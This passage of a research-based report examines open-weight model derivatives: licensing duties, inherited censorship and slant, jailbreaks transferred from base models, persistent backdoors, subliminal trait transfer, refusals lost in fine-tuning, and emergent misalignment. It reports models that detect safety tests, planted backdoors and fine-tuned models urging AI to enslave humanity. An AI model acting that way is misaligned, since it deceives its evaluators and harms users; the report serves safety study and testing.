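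A common claim is that companies may use MIT-licensed models without giving credit. Gizmochina, for example, wrote in an article about Cognition's SWE-1.5 and Cursor's first Composer that such licences allow commercial use "without mandatory credit". In practice, this is right for those two products because both companies offered them as a service. Even if Cognition did build SWE-1.5 on GLM-4.6, which has an MIT licence, it had no duty to tell its customers.

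The same statement would be wrong for Rakuten AI 3.0. Rakuten published the weights, and the MIT licence required every downloaded copy to include DeepSeek's notice, though it didn't require Rakuten to credit DeepSeek publicly.

### One derivative under each licence

Suppose a company fine-tunes a base model and calls the result Model X. It has 120 million monthly users and earns $60 million a year, or $5 million a month. The company is based outside the EU and had far fewer than 700 million users when Llama 4 came out. In the first case, it ships the weights to users inside an app, although the largest of these base models wouldn't fit on any phone. In the second, it offers the model only through a chat service.

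| Base model's licence | Users download the weights | Users get only a chat service |
|---|---|---|
| MIT | Include the copyright notice and licence text | No public credit |
| Apache 2.0 | Include the licence and notices; mark changed files | No public credit |
| Llama 4 | Include the agreement and Notice file; display "Built with Llama"; rename the model "Llama X" or similar | Same display and name |
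| Qwen Research License (3B) | No commercial use without another licence | Same |
| Qwen2.5-72B licence | Get Alibaba's permission; include the notice; credit Qwen in the documentation | Get permission; credit Qwen in the documentation |
| Kimi K2 | Include the notice; display "Kimi K2" in the interface | Same display |
| Kimi K3 | Include the notice; display "Kimi K3" in the interface | Same display; possibly a separate agreement |
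| MiniMax M3 | Include the notice; display "Built with MiniMax M3"; get written authorization | Same display and authorization |

Model X's revenue of $5 million a month is well below Moonshot's $20 million threshold, but its 120 million users are enough to trigger the display rule. The MiniMax licence has no user threshold, but the company needs authorization under it because Model X earns more than $20 million a year.

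It is unclear whether the chat service counts as Model as a Service under Kimi K3's licence. Its users decide what to type, which gives them some control over the inputs, but the company could reply that Model X is an end-user product and that customers can't change the model's settings or training. If the company also sells access to any language model through a programming interface, however, it runs a Model as a Service business. With $60 million in revenue, it would then need Moonshot's agreement before using K3 even in the chat service.

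The exemption for certified partners could also free Model X from displaying "Kimi K3". Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through the hosting company Fireworks, and a similar arrangement for K3 might require no public credit if the host is a certified partner. It is unclear whether this covers a derivative that the customer has trained, because the exemption, unlike the other conditions, mentions "the Software" but not derivative works.

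Moonshot's original sentence was ambiguous too. In *A new kind of badgeware license?*, Duan (2025) asked whether cleaning a dataset with Kimi and training another model on it would count as using Kimi for that model. Duan also asked how to count monthly users when the licence lets one company sublicense the model to others. If Model X's developer let ten other companies use it, for instance, it would be unclear from the licence whether to add up their users.

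### How often derivatives drop or change the licence

Changes of licence are common on Hugging Face. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) compared 320,065 pairs of parent models and derivatives and found that the licence differed in 14.98 percent. Most changes went from restrictive terms to permissive ones. Developers who replaced Google's Gemma licence, which requires them to pass on its terms, most often chose Apache 2.0 or MIT. They cannot waive Google's conditions, so many of these changes are probably violations. Other licence changes are lawful, such as MiniMax's for Music 3.

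Licences are most often missing from adapters, small files of extra weights that modify a base model when loaded with it. *AI Supply Chain Galaxy* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2026) checked 908,449 models with automated rules. The licence was missing in 56.67 percent of adapter derivations, and the terms differed from the base model's in 8.05 percent of fine-tuning links. The paper's headline figure, that 55.46 percent of models have a compliance risk or a metadata problem, is less useful because it counts missing labels together with real conflicts. The paper describes its rules as a rough guide to risk, not a legal judgment.

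Labelling a model "MIT" doesn't fulfil the MIT licence, which requires including the licence text and copyright notice. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, looked for both in the files of 4,077 models labelled MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD. Of these, 95.8 percent lacked the full licence text, and only 3.2 percent had both the text and a copyright notice. Someone who builds on one of the other models may find no notice to preserve. By comparison, 74.2 percent of software applications on GitHub complied.

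Studies of the next step, from a model to an application that uses it, report even larger losses. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) covered 136,375 software repositories and found that 35.5 percent of model-to-application links replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) covered 232,270 chains from dataset to model to application and found that AI-specific licences such as Llama's survived this step only 4.2 percent of the time. For example, 314 of 321 applications with a known licence dropped the terms of StarCoder, a code-writing model whose licence forbids certain uses.

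These application figures probably overstate the number of violations. Many GitHub repositories contain only code that downloads a model from Hugging Face. Developers can release that code under the MIT licence without claiming anything about the weights, which keep their own terms. But a company copying the repository may see "MIT" and never check the model's licence.

In *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (2026), Wang, Chen and colleagues traced 12,180 software repositories to 3,988 models and their bases and datasets, and found at least one licence conflict in 52 percent of the chains. They counted some combinations of MIT and Apache 2.0 as conflicts, though developers routinely combine the two by keeping both notices. They reported 60 problems to developers, who had confirmed 11 at the time of writing.

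Like the Korean count of derivatives, all of these studies rely on what uploaders declare, so they miss undisclosed bases. *modelDNA* (2026) cites a measurement that more than 60 percent of models on Hugging Face have no documented parent. If a developer hides a MiniMax base and labels the derivative Apache 2.0, it will appear in these studies as a model with no parent and a valid licence.

### Whether copyright protects weights

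A base developer can enforce its licence most easily if copyright protects the weights, and courts have not settled whether it does. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley give two reasons why American law may not protect weights. Copyright requires a human author, but a program calculates the weights, even though people choose the training data and may steer the model toward certain views. Copyright also excludes systems and methods of operation, and weights largely serve to make the model work.

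EU law may offer another basis. It gives database makers a separate "sui generis" right, which rewards investment and doesn't depend on creativity. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) argues that this right could protect weights, including those of a fine-tuned model. That is doubtful, because EU law defines a database as a collection of independent items that users can access individually, and a single weight means nothing without the others. The right is also generally reserved for makers based in the EU, so it would do little for DeepSeek or Moonshot.

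Whether copyright protects the weights determines whom the base developer can pursue. If it does, a company that copies the weights without meeting the licence's conditions infringes the copyright, and the owner can ask a court to stop the distribution. This applies even if the company got the weights from someone else and never saw the licence. *Don't Trust the Label* cites a Milan court ruling that treated commercial distribution of software as infringement after the distributor failed to comply with a BSD licence.

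Without copyright or a similar right, the licence is at best a contract, which binds only those who accepted it. A company that downloads a rebadged model has accepted the rebadger's terms and may never have heard of the base developer. Even in a claim against the rebadger, damages for a missing notice would be hard to calculate, though damages for an unpaid commercial licence would be easier. Some American courts also hold that copyright law overrides contract claims that are too similar to copyright claims.

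Copyright protects most code and documentation, which developers usually release along with the weights. A complaint about borrowed inference code, like the one against Upstage, therefore has a firmer legal basis than a complaint about weights alone.

What counts as a derivative in law is also unsettled. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) lists fine-tuned models, a model's outputs and models distilled from those outputs among the candidates. Because distillation doesn't have to copy any weights, the base model's owner might have a good copyright case over a fine-tuned model but none over a distilled one.

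So far, public complaints have often been enough to get missing credit restored. Rakuten restored DeepSeek's notice and IplanRio named both parent models of Rio 3.5 within hours or days of such complaints, without a court ruling. A buyer shouldn't rely on the legal uncertainty, because keeping a notice takes almost no effort and a dispute over a missing commercial licence could interrupt a service. If the supplier's model is built on a MiniMax model, the buyer should ask to see MiniMax's authorization, since a supplier can't pass on rights it doesn't have.

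### Attribution and safety

None of these licences makes the base developer responsible for a derivative's behavior. The MIT licence provides the software "as is", without any warranty, and disclaims its authors' liability for any claim. Moonshot and MiniMax copy this language, and Moonshot also disclaims any warranty for the model's outputs. These clauses set terms between a developer and its licensees. Whether they hold against an injured person who accepted no licence is a separate legal question.

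Use restrictions don't require safety testing either. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* forbids developers to hide "known dangers" of their AI systems from end users. This is the closest any of these terms come to a safety duty, but a company that runs no tests will know of few dangers. MiniMax bans a list of harmful uses but doesn't require anyone to check how readily a fine-tuned version of M3 would assist with them.

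The MIT licence allows a company to fine-tune a model in a way that weakens its refusals, then sell it as a service under a new name without disclosing the base model or running safety tests.

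## Traits a derivative keeps from its base

In measurements, some of a base model's traits survive a new developer's training almost intact, while others fade without anyone trying to remove them. Much of the evidence comes from models that researchers altered on purpose, so it shows what can survive but not how often it does in released products. The House Homeland Security Committee takes a stronger view in the foreword to a joint investigation with the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. It describes companies downloading, adapting and renaming a model, with each product "carrying the original model's training and behavior".

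### Political refusals and slanted answers

Chinese law requires AI services for the public in mainland China to uphold "socialist core values". A February 2024 standard includes a test in which a model must refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of questions it is supposed to reject. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) found no provision in these rules on publishing weights. But developers meet the rules partly through training, and its effects stay in the weights that foreigners download.

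Ito and Takaguchi (2025), in *Exporting Ideologies via AI?*, measured what Chinese models kept after Japanese companies retrained them. They asked the models 300 questions in Chinese from a test set that a Chinese standards institute and Fudan University had published, and counted the answers containing phrases such as "I cannot answer" or "as an AI language model".

| Models | Number tested | Share of answers with such phrases |
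|---|---|---|
| All Chinese models | 17 | 40.7% |
| Qwen models among them | 9 | 54.2% |
| Japanese derivatives of Qwen | 4 | 11.7% (0, 0, 11.0 and 35.7%) |
| Llama | 4 | 5.8% |

The Qwen figure is the average of the nine models' separate results. It is the fairer comparison, because all four derivatives descend from Qwen and some other Chinese models refused very little. On average, the derivatives refused about a fifth as often as the Qwen models, but one still refused more than a third of the questions. All four had been further pretrained on Japanese text, and Ito and Takaguchi could not tell why two of them had lost the trait completely.

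Counting refusal phrases can overstate or understate censorship. Some of the questions ask for help spreading false information, which developers outside China might also want a model to refuse, and one Llama 2 model refused 21.3 percent of the questions. The count also misses fluent answers that repeat the official Chinese position, such as one derivative's description of Taiwan as "an inseparable part of China".

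The China Media Project looked for such answers in its study for the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency. It tested models from ten companies, including several derivatives, and found none completely free of official Chinese messaging. ABEJA's Japanese model, a derivative of Qwen2.5, listed the allegations of abuses in Xinjiang alongside Chinese government denials, and once described itself as a product of Alibaba Cloud. The model acknowledged Japan's presence in the Senkaku Islands when a question used only their Japanese name, but when the question added the Chinese name, Diaoyu, it said they had been Chinese territory since ancient times.

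NurAI, a Malaysian model for Muslim users, is derived from DeepSeek V3. When the China Media Project asked it in English about the history of Taiwan "as its own country", it gave a balanced answer, but when the testers mistyped the phrase as "it's own country", it answered that Taiwan had always been part of China. The project also tested a Singaporean government-backed model trained on Qwen3, which repeated official Chinese messaging in some languages but not in others. That description fits Qwen-SEA-LION, whose base AI Singapore had named from the start. Disclosing a base therefore doesn't remove the traits inherited from it, though buyers who know the base can check for them. The project used only a few prompts per topic and calculated no rates, so its results show that slant survives in released products but not how often users would see it.

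The evidence on distillation is conflicting. *R1dacted* (2025) collected 10,030 English prompts that DeepSeek R1 censored but three American models did not flag as harmful. The six smaller Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 censored only 0.15 to 0.30 percent of the prompts. DeepSeek V3, which contributed to R1's training, censored 13.4 percent. Selecting prompts that R1 censored exaggerates the gap between R1 and the other models, but a rate below 1 percent is still very low.

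*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) reached the opposite result on what seems to be one of the same six models, the 70-billion-parameter distillation into Llama. That model refused every group of China-related topics tested, while Meta's Llama 3.3 refused none. The two studies used different prompts and settings. Almost all the refusals came when the model skipped its reasoning, so the way the hosting software begins an answer may explain part of the difference. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes R1's censorship as transferring to the models distilled from it, which is too simple given these results.

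*R1dacted* also tested whether someone could deliberately pass on censorship through distillation. Adding 30 censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 ordinary training examples made a Qwen model censor 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, while its scores on mathematics and science tests barely fell. A developer who doesn't check a teacher model's answers could therefore unknowingly train censorship into a new model with a few dozen of them, and ordinary benchmarks wouldn't reveal it.

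### Attempts to train the slant out

The American AI search company Perplexity retrained R1 to answer political questions and released the result as R1-1776. *R1dacted* found no censorship left in it. But *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* tested Perplexity's 70-billion-parameter version and found that a copy stored at 8-bit precision refused ten groups of topics that the full-precision copy answered. Perplexity had evaluated the full-precision copy during development but served the 8-bit one to customers. It had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

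Rounding weights to a lower-precision format may have undone some of Perplexity's fine-tuning. If fine-tuning raises a weight from 0.500 to 0.503 and the format stores weights in steps of 0.01, both values round to 0.50 and the change disappears. Small changes spread across many weights are especially vulnerable to this.

Removing refusals doesn't necessarily change what a model says once it answers. Many models have "abliterated" copies, whose weights someone has edited to suppress refusals in general. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (Ko, 2026) compared such a copy of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next with the original. Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, scored their answers from −1 for consistent agreement with Beijing's position to +1 for consistent agreement with Taiwan's constitutional position. The edit removed every refusal about the events of 1989 and raised the scores by 0.21 to 0.34. The edited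 model still affirmed, in English and in both Chinese scripts, that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic.

This makes sense because the edit adds no new information about Taiwan. A four-sentence system prompt worked much better, raising the edited model's scores to between 0.93 and 0.97. But a system prompt leaves the weights unchanged, so the next developer to build on them has to deal with the slant again.

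Two companies that publish corrected versions of Qwen report large improvements. According to *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models*, Interpretic AI found that Qwen3.8-27B censored its answers to 98 of 113 sensitive questions in Chinese, and to only four after the company edited the model's weights. Interpretic does not name the model that graded the answers, and it warns that an uncensored answer may still be wrong.

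The other company, Hirundo, found a less obvious trait in Qwen3-Coder, a coding model. When the system prompt named a US defence contractor as the client, 70 percent of the apps the model wrote were vulnerable to at least one standard attack, compared with 59 percent when it named a Chinese defence contractor. Retraining made that gap statistically insignificant, though a gap between the US contractor and a neutral client remained in one comparison. Hirundo tried 11 tasks and studied only the one with the clearest gap. As of 1 November 2026, no outsider seemed to have replicated either company's results.

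The testing company Vals AI asked models hundreds of political questions in several languages. Ozerov (2026) reports in *How pro-China are Chinese models?* that some fine-tunes of Qwen leaned less toward official Chinese positions, but that the original lean could still "creep out". Recent Chinese models other than DeepSeek's rarely refused and more often endorsed the official position, so a buyer who counts only refusals may miss most of the slant.

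### Slant with other causes

A slanted answer doesn't prove that a model has a Chinese base. Ko also tested Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, which Nvidia compressed from one of its own larger models. The model's probability of affirming that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic was 0.91 when the statement was in the Simplified characters used in mainland China, and 0.06 when it was in the Traditional characters used in Taiwan. In a sample of 740,000 web documents, Beijing's terms appeared 3.7 times as often in Simplified text about Taiwan as in Traditional text about it. The model may have learned the difference from such text, or from the training data that Nvidia generated with Chinese models.

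A new developer can also introduce slant by accident. *'Multi-part case study on China's media' finds that AI models can't hallucinate* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a study in *Nature* in which researchers trained Meta's Llama 2 on 6,400 examples of news scripted by the Chinese state. The retrained model's answer was more favorable to Beijing than the original's nearly 80 percent of the time.

Some of the censorship in Chinese products comes from filters that run on the developer's servers and aren't included with the weights. The China Media Project found that Kimi's website stopped some answers partway through and replaced them with a refusal. The downloadable model lacked this filter but gave more slanted answers, perhaps because it had no web search.

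Political refusals also seem rare in routine work. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) recorded 18 in 23,736 attempts by eight Chinese models, or 0.08 percent. Three DeepSeek models refused the same five questions about the liquor company Kweichow Moutai, whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. A bank could easily use such a model for months without noticing any refusals, though a newspaper or a school would probably notice them much sooner.

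### Attacks developed on the base

A derivative can keep its base's vulnerability to jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. An attacker can download the base, develop a jailbreak on it in private, and then use that jailbreak on a derivative whose weights are secret. Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals by itself.

In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested whether attack prompts that work on a base model also work on its derivatives. They fine-tuned each of eight base models, including versions of Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemma, on five datasets, and counted an attack as successful only if the same prompt worked on both base and derivative. Their strongest attack succeeded on 62.6 to 89.0 percent of 100 harmful requests, depending on the base. Older attacks that didn't use the base succeeded on at most 25.4 percent,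 except for one developed on Llama 2, which reached 40.2 percent on derivatives of that model.

Further changes to the derivatives helped only a little. Success rates were still 54 to 76 percent after training on human preferences and 57 to 86 percent after storing the weights at lower precision.

The attack often worked on more than 60 percent of requests even when Tan and colleagues developed it on a model other than the target's base. Many unrelated models therefore have similar weaknesses, perhaps because their developers use similar data and safety training. Knowing the base makes an attack more likely to succeed, but attacks often succeed without that knowledge.

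Tan and colleagues made all 40 derivatives themselves, from models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. There is less evidence from released products. The China Media Project found that a simple trick that worked on Qwen2.5 also worked on ABEJA's derivative. NurAI resisted a trick that worked on DeepSeek, but a different trick worked on it. A handful of attempts can show that a weakness exists, but not how much of it came from the base.

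Keeping the base secret gives a company little protection, because attackers can identify it with the same fingerprinting methods investigators use. The secrecy also stops customers from acting on warnings. If someone publishes a new attack on DeepSeek, a buyer who doesn't know that its "domestic" model descends from DeepSeek has no reason to test the model against that attack.

### Backdoors

A backdoor is hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a certain phrase. The model otherwise behaves normally, so ordinary tests miss it.

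Researchers have known for years that a backdoor can survive a new developer's training. Chang and colleagues cite three early demonstrations. In 2020, Kurita and colleagues altered pretrained weights so that a backdoor survived fine-tuning. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues built models whose deceptive or trigger-dependent behavior persisted through fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and training against attacks, and Cheng and colleagues made backdoors that passed from a teacher model to its student through distillation.

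Newer experiments differ widely on how often a backdoor still works after further training. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) studied agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks. Its planted backdoor still worked after thousands of clean training examples, more than 90 percent of the time on one benchmark and every time on another. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the success rate fell to about 40 percent after further training on sorting news articles. The compromised model sorted the articles correctly 91.55 percent of the time, against 91.68 percent for one trained from a clean base, so a developer who checked only that task would have seen nothing wrong.

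*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) tested a broad range of ordinary backdoors and found that later fine-tuning could erase a backdoor, weaken it, leave it intact or redirect its behavior. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) identify two likely reasons for such differences: the backdoor's initial strength, and how far the developer's training pushes the weights in directions compatible with the backdoor.

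Zhan and colleagues then designed a backdoor to survive further training. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, it worked 74 percent of the time after fine-tuning, compared with 20 percent for an ordinary backdoor. It worked 76 percent of the time when reinforcement learning followed the fine-tuning, and the model did its normal tasks about as well as before. A developer's own training may remove much of an ordinary backdoor, but it is a poor defence against an attacker who has planned for that training.

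In all these recent experiments, the researchers planted the backdoors themselves, and none of the work confirms a backdoor in a released national or commercial base model. The closest finding in a released model is the security gap Hirundo reported in Qwen3-Coder. It is far from a confirmed backdoor, because the model wrote vulnerable apps for every client and Hirundo says it can't tell whether anyone created the gap on purpose.

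It is also hard to prove that a base is clean. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted in Willison (2025), argues that open weights can't conclusively rule out backdoors when the training data is secret. Lambert was writing about Chinese models, but his argument applies equally to American or European developers that keep their data private.

### Traits passed through unrelated data

A model can pick up a trait from text that has no visible connection to it, an effect called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original experiment, by Cloud and colleagues in 2025. They instructed a teacher model to be obsessed with cats, had it continue lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982", and fine-tuned a student model on the numbers. Afterward, the student sometimes named the cat as its favorite animal. The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and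 GPT-4.1 models, and researchers have also found it in small Qwen and Gemma models.

A simplified calculation shows why a shared base matters. Suppose the student starts with weights θ and the teacher has weights θ + Δ, where Δ produces the trait. If Δ is small, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ, where J is a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. One small training step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's changes the student's weights by

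η JᵀJΔ

where η is the step size. To see whether this moves the student toward the teacher, multiply it by Δ:

Δᵀ(η JᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²

The result is never negative, so the student's weights move toward the teacher's, or at least not away from them, even if the training text consists only of numbers. Some of the trait can transfer with that movement.

The calculation fails if the student starts from unrelated weights, because Δ then describes changes to weights that serve a different function in the student. Cloud and colleagues' experiments fit this explanation, since the trait generally did not pass between models with different bases. Real training uses sampled text and many steps, so the calculation shows why the effect is possible but not how strong it will be.

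*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student trained on such data moved toward traits related to the teacher's as well as the teacher's own trait, especially early in training. A developer who tests only for the trait it suspects may miss the others.

Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training small added matrices and leaving the original weights unchanged. If that is right, the effect is less of a concern for a company that retrains all of a model's weights.

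The researchers chose the teacher's trait in these experiments, so the results don't show that any released model has acquired a trait this way. But developers do create the conditions for it. Nvidia, for example, uses Qwen models both as bases and as sources of training text. If a Qwen teacher had an unwanted political slant, removing every mention of politics from its text might not stop a Qwen-based student from acquiring that slant. A developer who doesn't know that its base descends from Qwen wouldn't know to be careful with Qwen's text.

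### Looking for traits when the base is unknown

Further training sometimes removes inherited traits, but not reliably. Two of the four Japanese derivatives had no refusals left in Ito and Takaguchi's test, and most of the crude backdoor in Qwen2.5-Coder disappeared. But a developer can't be sure a trait is gone without testing for it. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that products built on DeepSeek can inherit its restrictions without their users' knowledge. If a company hides which base it used, anyone who fine-tunes its model further can also inherit the base's restrictions unknowingly.

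Testers can easily ask any model about Tiananmen Square, but several of the problems in released models appeared only under conditions that few testers would try without a reason, such as using the Chinese name for a group of Japanese-controlled islands or running a copy stored at 8-bit precision. Rakuten gave companies that downloaded Rakuten AI 3.0 on its first day no notice that they should test for DeepSeek's behavior. The China Media Project says that removing the slant takes time, money and a knowledge of China that most developers lack.

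Knowing the base also helps test a model's internal values. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) located a feature related to alignment with the Chinese government in both DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, and set up a test of how strengthening or weakening it affects the models' answers. A developer who knows its model descends from Qwen3 could check whether that feature remains.

Identifying a derivative's base may not be enough to defend against a backdoor. One defence that *Malice in Agentland* tested starts by subtracting the base's weights from the derivative's, which is impossible if the base is unknown. If the backdoor was already in the base, the difference will contain little of it, because both models have it. The investigator would then need an earlier, clean version of the base, which perhaps only the base's developer has.

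## Deciding which safety tests must be run again

A company that fine-tunes a well-known model needs its own safety results unless three claims are true: someone has already tested the base model, fine-tuning changed the weights only a little, and a small change in weights causes only a small change in behavior. These claims are tempting because they would let the company rely on the base model's results instead of testing the fine-tuned model.

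### Whether anyone tested the base

Buyers usually can't confirm that anyone tested a Chinese base model for safety. The American research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It could match a published safety result to the specific model for only 31 of them, or 3.6 percent (China Economic Review, *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*, 2026). Nine of the 31 had such a result by launch day. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 of the 857 models.

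The companies may have run tests privately, but developers can't use results they haven't seen. The count covers only Chinese companies, so it doesn't show whether American or European ones do better. Still, the nine include Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai), which made nearly all the base models in the disputes of 2025 and 2026.

Government evaluators have filled part of the gap. The most active is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST and now named the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In 2025 it tested three DeepSeek models on 19 benchmarks and found them far easier to hijack and jailbreak than leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. It has since evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2,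 GLM-5.3 and, together with the UK's AI Security Institute, Kimi K3.

Much of this work measures a model's capabilities rather than what it will refuse to do. For Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI reported on cyber skills, software engineering, science and mathematics. Its main finding on DeepSeek V4 Pro was that the model's capabilities were about eight months behind the frontier. UK AISI compared cyber skills and put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the best closed models. None of these models is a Qwen model, although Qwen was the base of nearly half the Korean derivatives.

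CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is more useful for judging a derivative because it also covers refusals and agent hijacking, on which Z.ai had published no results. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran an 8-bit copy on its own servers, so its results cover only one version of the base model at one precision. It warns that the same model may behave differently through Z.ai's interface or another host's, especially on safety tests, and it did not test copies modified to remove refusals.

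China's own results are harder to use. CAICT, a state research institute, evaluated 15 models from three Chinese companies in July 2025. It anonymized most of the results it reported, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, so a developer can't look up its base model in them.

A published result can also make a base model look safer than it is. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the research group Neo Research found that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can detect when they are being evaluated. If a base model behaves better in a test than in use, its result isn't a reliable guide to its own behavior, let alone a derivative's.

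### How far the weights moved

Whether a derivative "differs little" from its base depends on what its developer did. LoRA adds matrices that typically have less than 1 percent as many parameters as the model. By contrast, humain-m3 and Composer 2 both had a great deal of further training. A merge such as Rio 3.5 may be very different from both of its parent models.

Anyone with both sets of weights can check this claim by dividing the length of the change, ‖Δ‖, by the length of the original weights, ‖θ‖. This ratio is less informative than it looks because it doesn't account for the direction of the change.

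Suppose that a model's inclination to refuse a certain request is a score s, and that it refuses with probability σ(s), where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. For a small change in the weights,

s(θ + Δ) ≈ s(θ) + g · Δ

where g lists how strongly the score responds to each weight. The length of Δ limits how large the effect can be, but the direction decides how large it is. A long Δ perpendicular to g leaves the refusal alone. A short one pointing against g can remove it. If the score starts at 2, the model refuses 88 percent of the time. Lower the score by 3 and it refuses 27 percent of the time, even though the two sets of weights may have a cosine similarity of 0.99 or more.

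### What ordinary fine-tuning does to refusals

Researchers have known since 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model answer more harmful requests. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca, a general set of harmless instructions and answers, and the share of harmful requests it answered rose from 0.3 to 16.1 percent. They also removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals with ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. In 2024 He and colleagues selected the 100 harmless examples that most resembled harmful ones by measures taken from the model itself. After training on those, a Llama 2 model answered more than 70 percent of harmful requests, compared with less than 20 percent after training on 100 random examples. Many of the selected examples were lists or mathematics problems, which developers are unlikely to screen out.

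Those models are old, and later results are more mixed. *SafeGene* (2026) fine-tuned models from five families on four tasks each. The average success rate of attacks rose from 32.2 to 39.9 percent, a real increase but much smaller than in the early results. The paper also proposes repairing the models with a small add-on, which lowered the average to 28.4 percent, below the original rate, with no loss of accuracy on the tasks.

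In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) at Canada's National Research Council fine-tuned four small chat models with LoRA and kept the version that did best on each task, as a company would. They then gave each model 1,840 unsafe requests and used Meta's Llama Guard classifier to judge the replies. The table shows the percentage of replies it judged harmful.

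| Model | Before | After mathematics problems | After science problems with reasoning | After true-or-false questions | After one-letter multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 | 17.1 | 10.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.0 | 8.5 | 14.2 | 5.2 | 48.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.8 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 7.1 | 35.8 |

The alarming figures in the last column are mostly measurement error. The Qwen models had learned to answer everything with a single letter, including dangerous requests, and Llama Guard classified many of those replies as unsafe, even though a reply of "C" to a request for a bomb recipe is harmless. The true-or-false column has the same weakness, which may make Qwen3-4B look safer than it is. In the two columns where the models still wrote proper answers, most of the changes are only a point or two, which could be chance with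 1,840 requests. The clear exception is Qwen3-4B, which became much safer.

The results also depended on the test. After training on mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B was safer than the original on one set of requests and less safe on another. The share of harmful responses generally rose during the first one or two passes through the training data and then fell back, for reasons that Vishnubhotla and colleagues can't yet explain. A developer who stops training early to save money may therefore release the model when that share is highest.

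*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same group, reports surprisingly large swings in safety results after trivial changes to the fine-tuning setup. So a developer can't rely on a published study of a similar fine-tune either.

Researchers made nearly all of these derivatives themselves. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) is an exception, starting from about 2,700 public derivatives of four small models and studying a few well-documented ones for each base model. Its sample is therefore more realistic, but also more favorable than the market because it leaves out rebadged models.

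Fine-tuning doesn't always make a model less safe, but nobody can yet predict from the base model's score how much safety will change, or even in which direction. The base model's refusal test results therefore can't be reused for the fine-tuned model.

### Narrow training and broad misbehavior

Testers know where to look for lost refusals, but narrow training can also change a model's behavior on subjects unrelated to the training data, an effect called emergent misalignment.

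In February 2025, Betley and colleagues reported fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user it was insecure. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming. About 20 percent of its answers to a selected set of these questions were misaligned, including claims that AI should enslave humanity and advice that could get the user killed. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The effect was weaker in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

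In a control experiment, the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class. The assistant wrote the same code, but the misalignment didn't appear. This suggests that without that request, the model learned something about the kind of assistant that would hide a flaw from a user, and applied it everywhere.

Later work made the effect seem less unusual. In June 2025 Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced it by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice on extreme sports, including models as small as half a billion parameters. Up to 40 percent of the answers were misaligned. In one case a rank-1 LoRA adapter was enough, which is about the smallest change fine-tuning can make to a model's weights. The version of Betley and colleagues' paper that *Nature* published in January 2026 reports rates of up to 50 percent in the worst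 affected models.

More encouragingly, OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that training on a few hundred good examples could restore an affected model, and that a recognizable pattern in its internal activations accompanied the misbehavior.

All of these researchers chose bad data on purpose, so their rates don't show how common the problem is among released derivatives. But a company could easily assemble a set of medical conversations with many wrong answers, and its own tests would probably cover only medicine. This is the best reason to include some open-ended questions on unrelated subjects in every retest, however narrow the fine-tuning was.

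### What carries over, test by test

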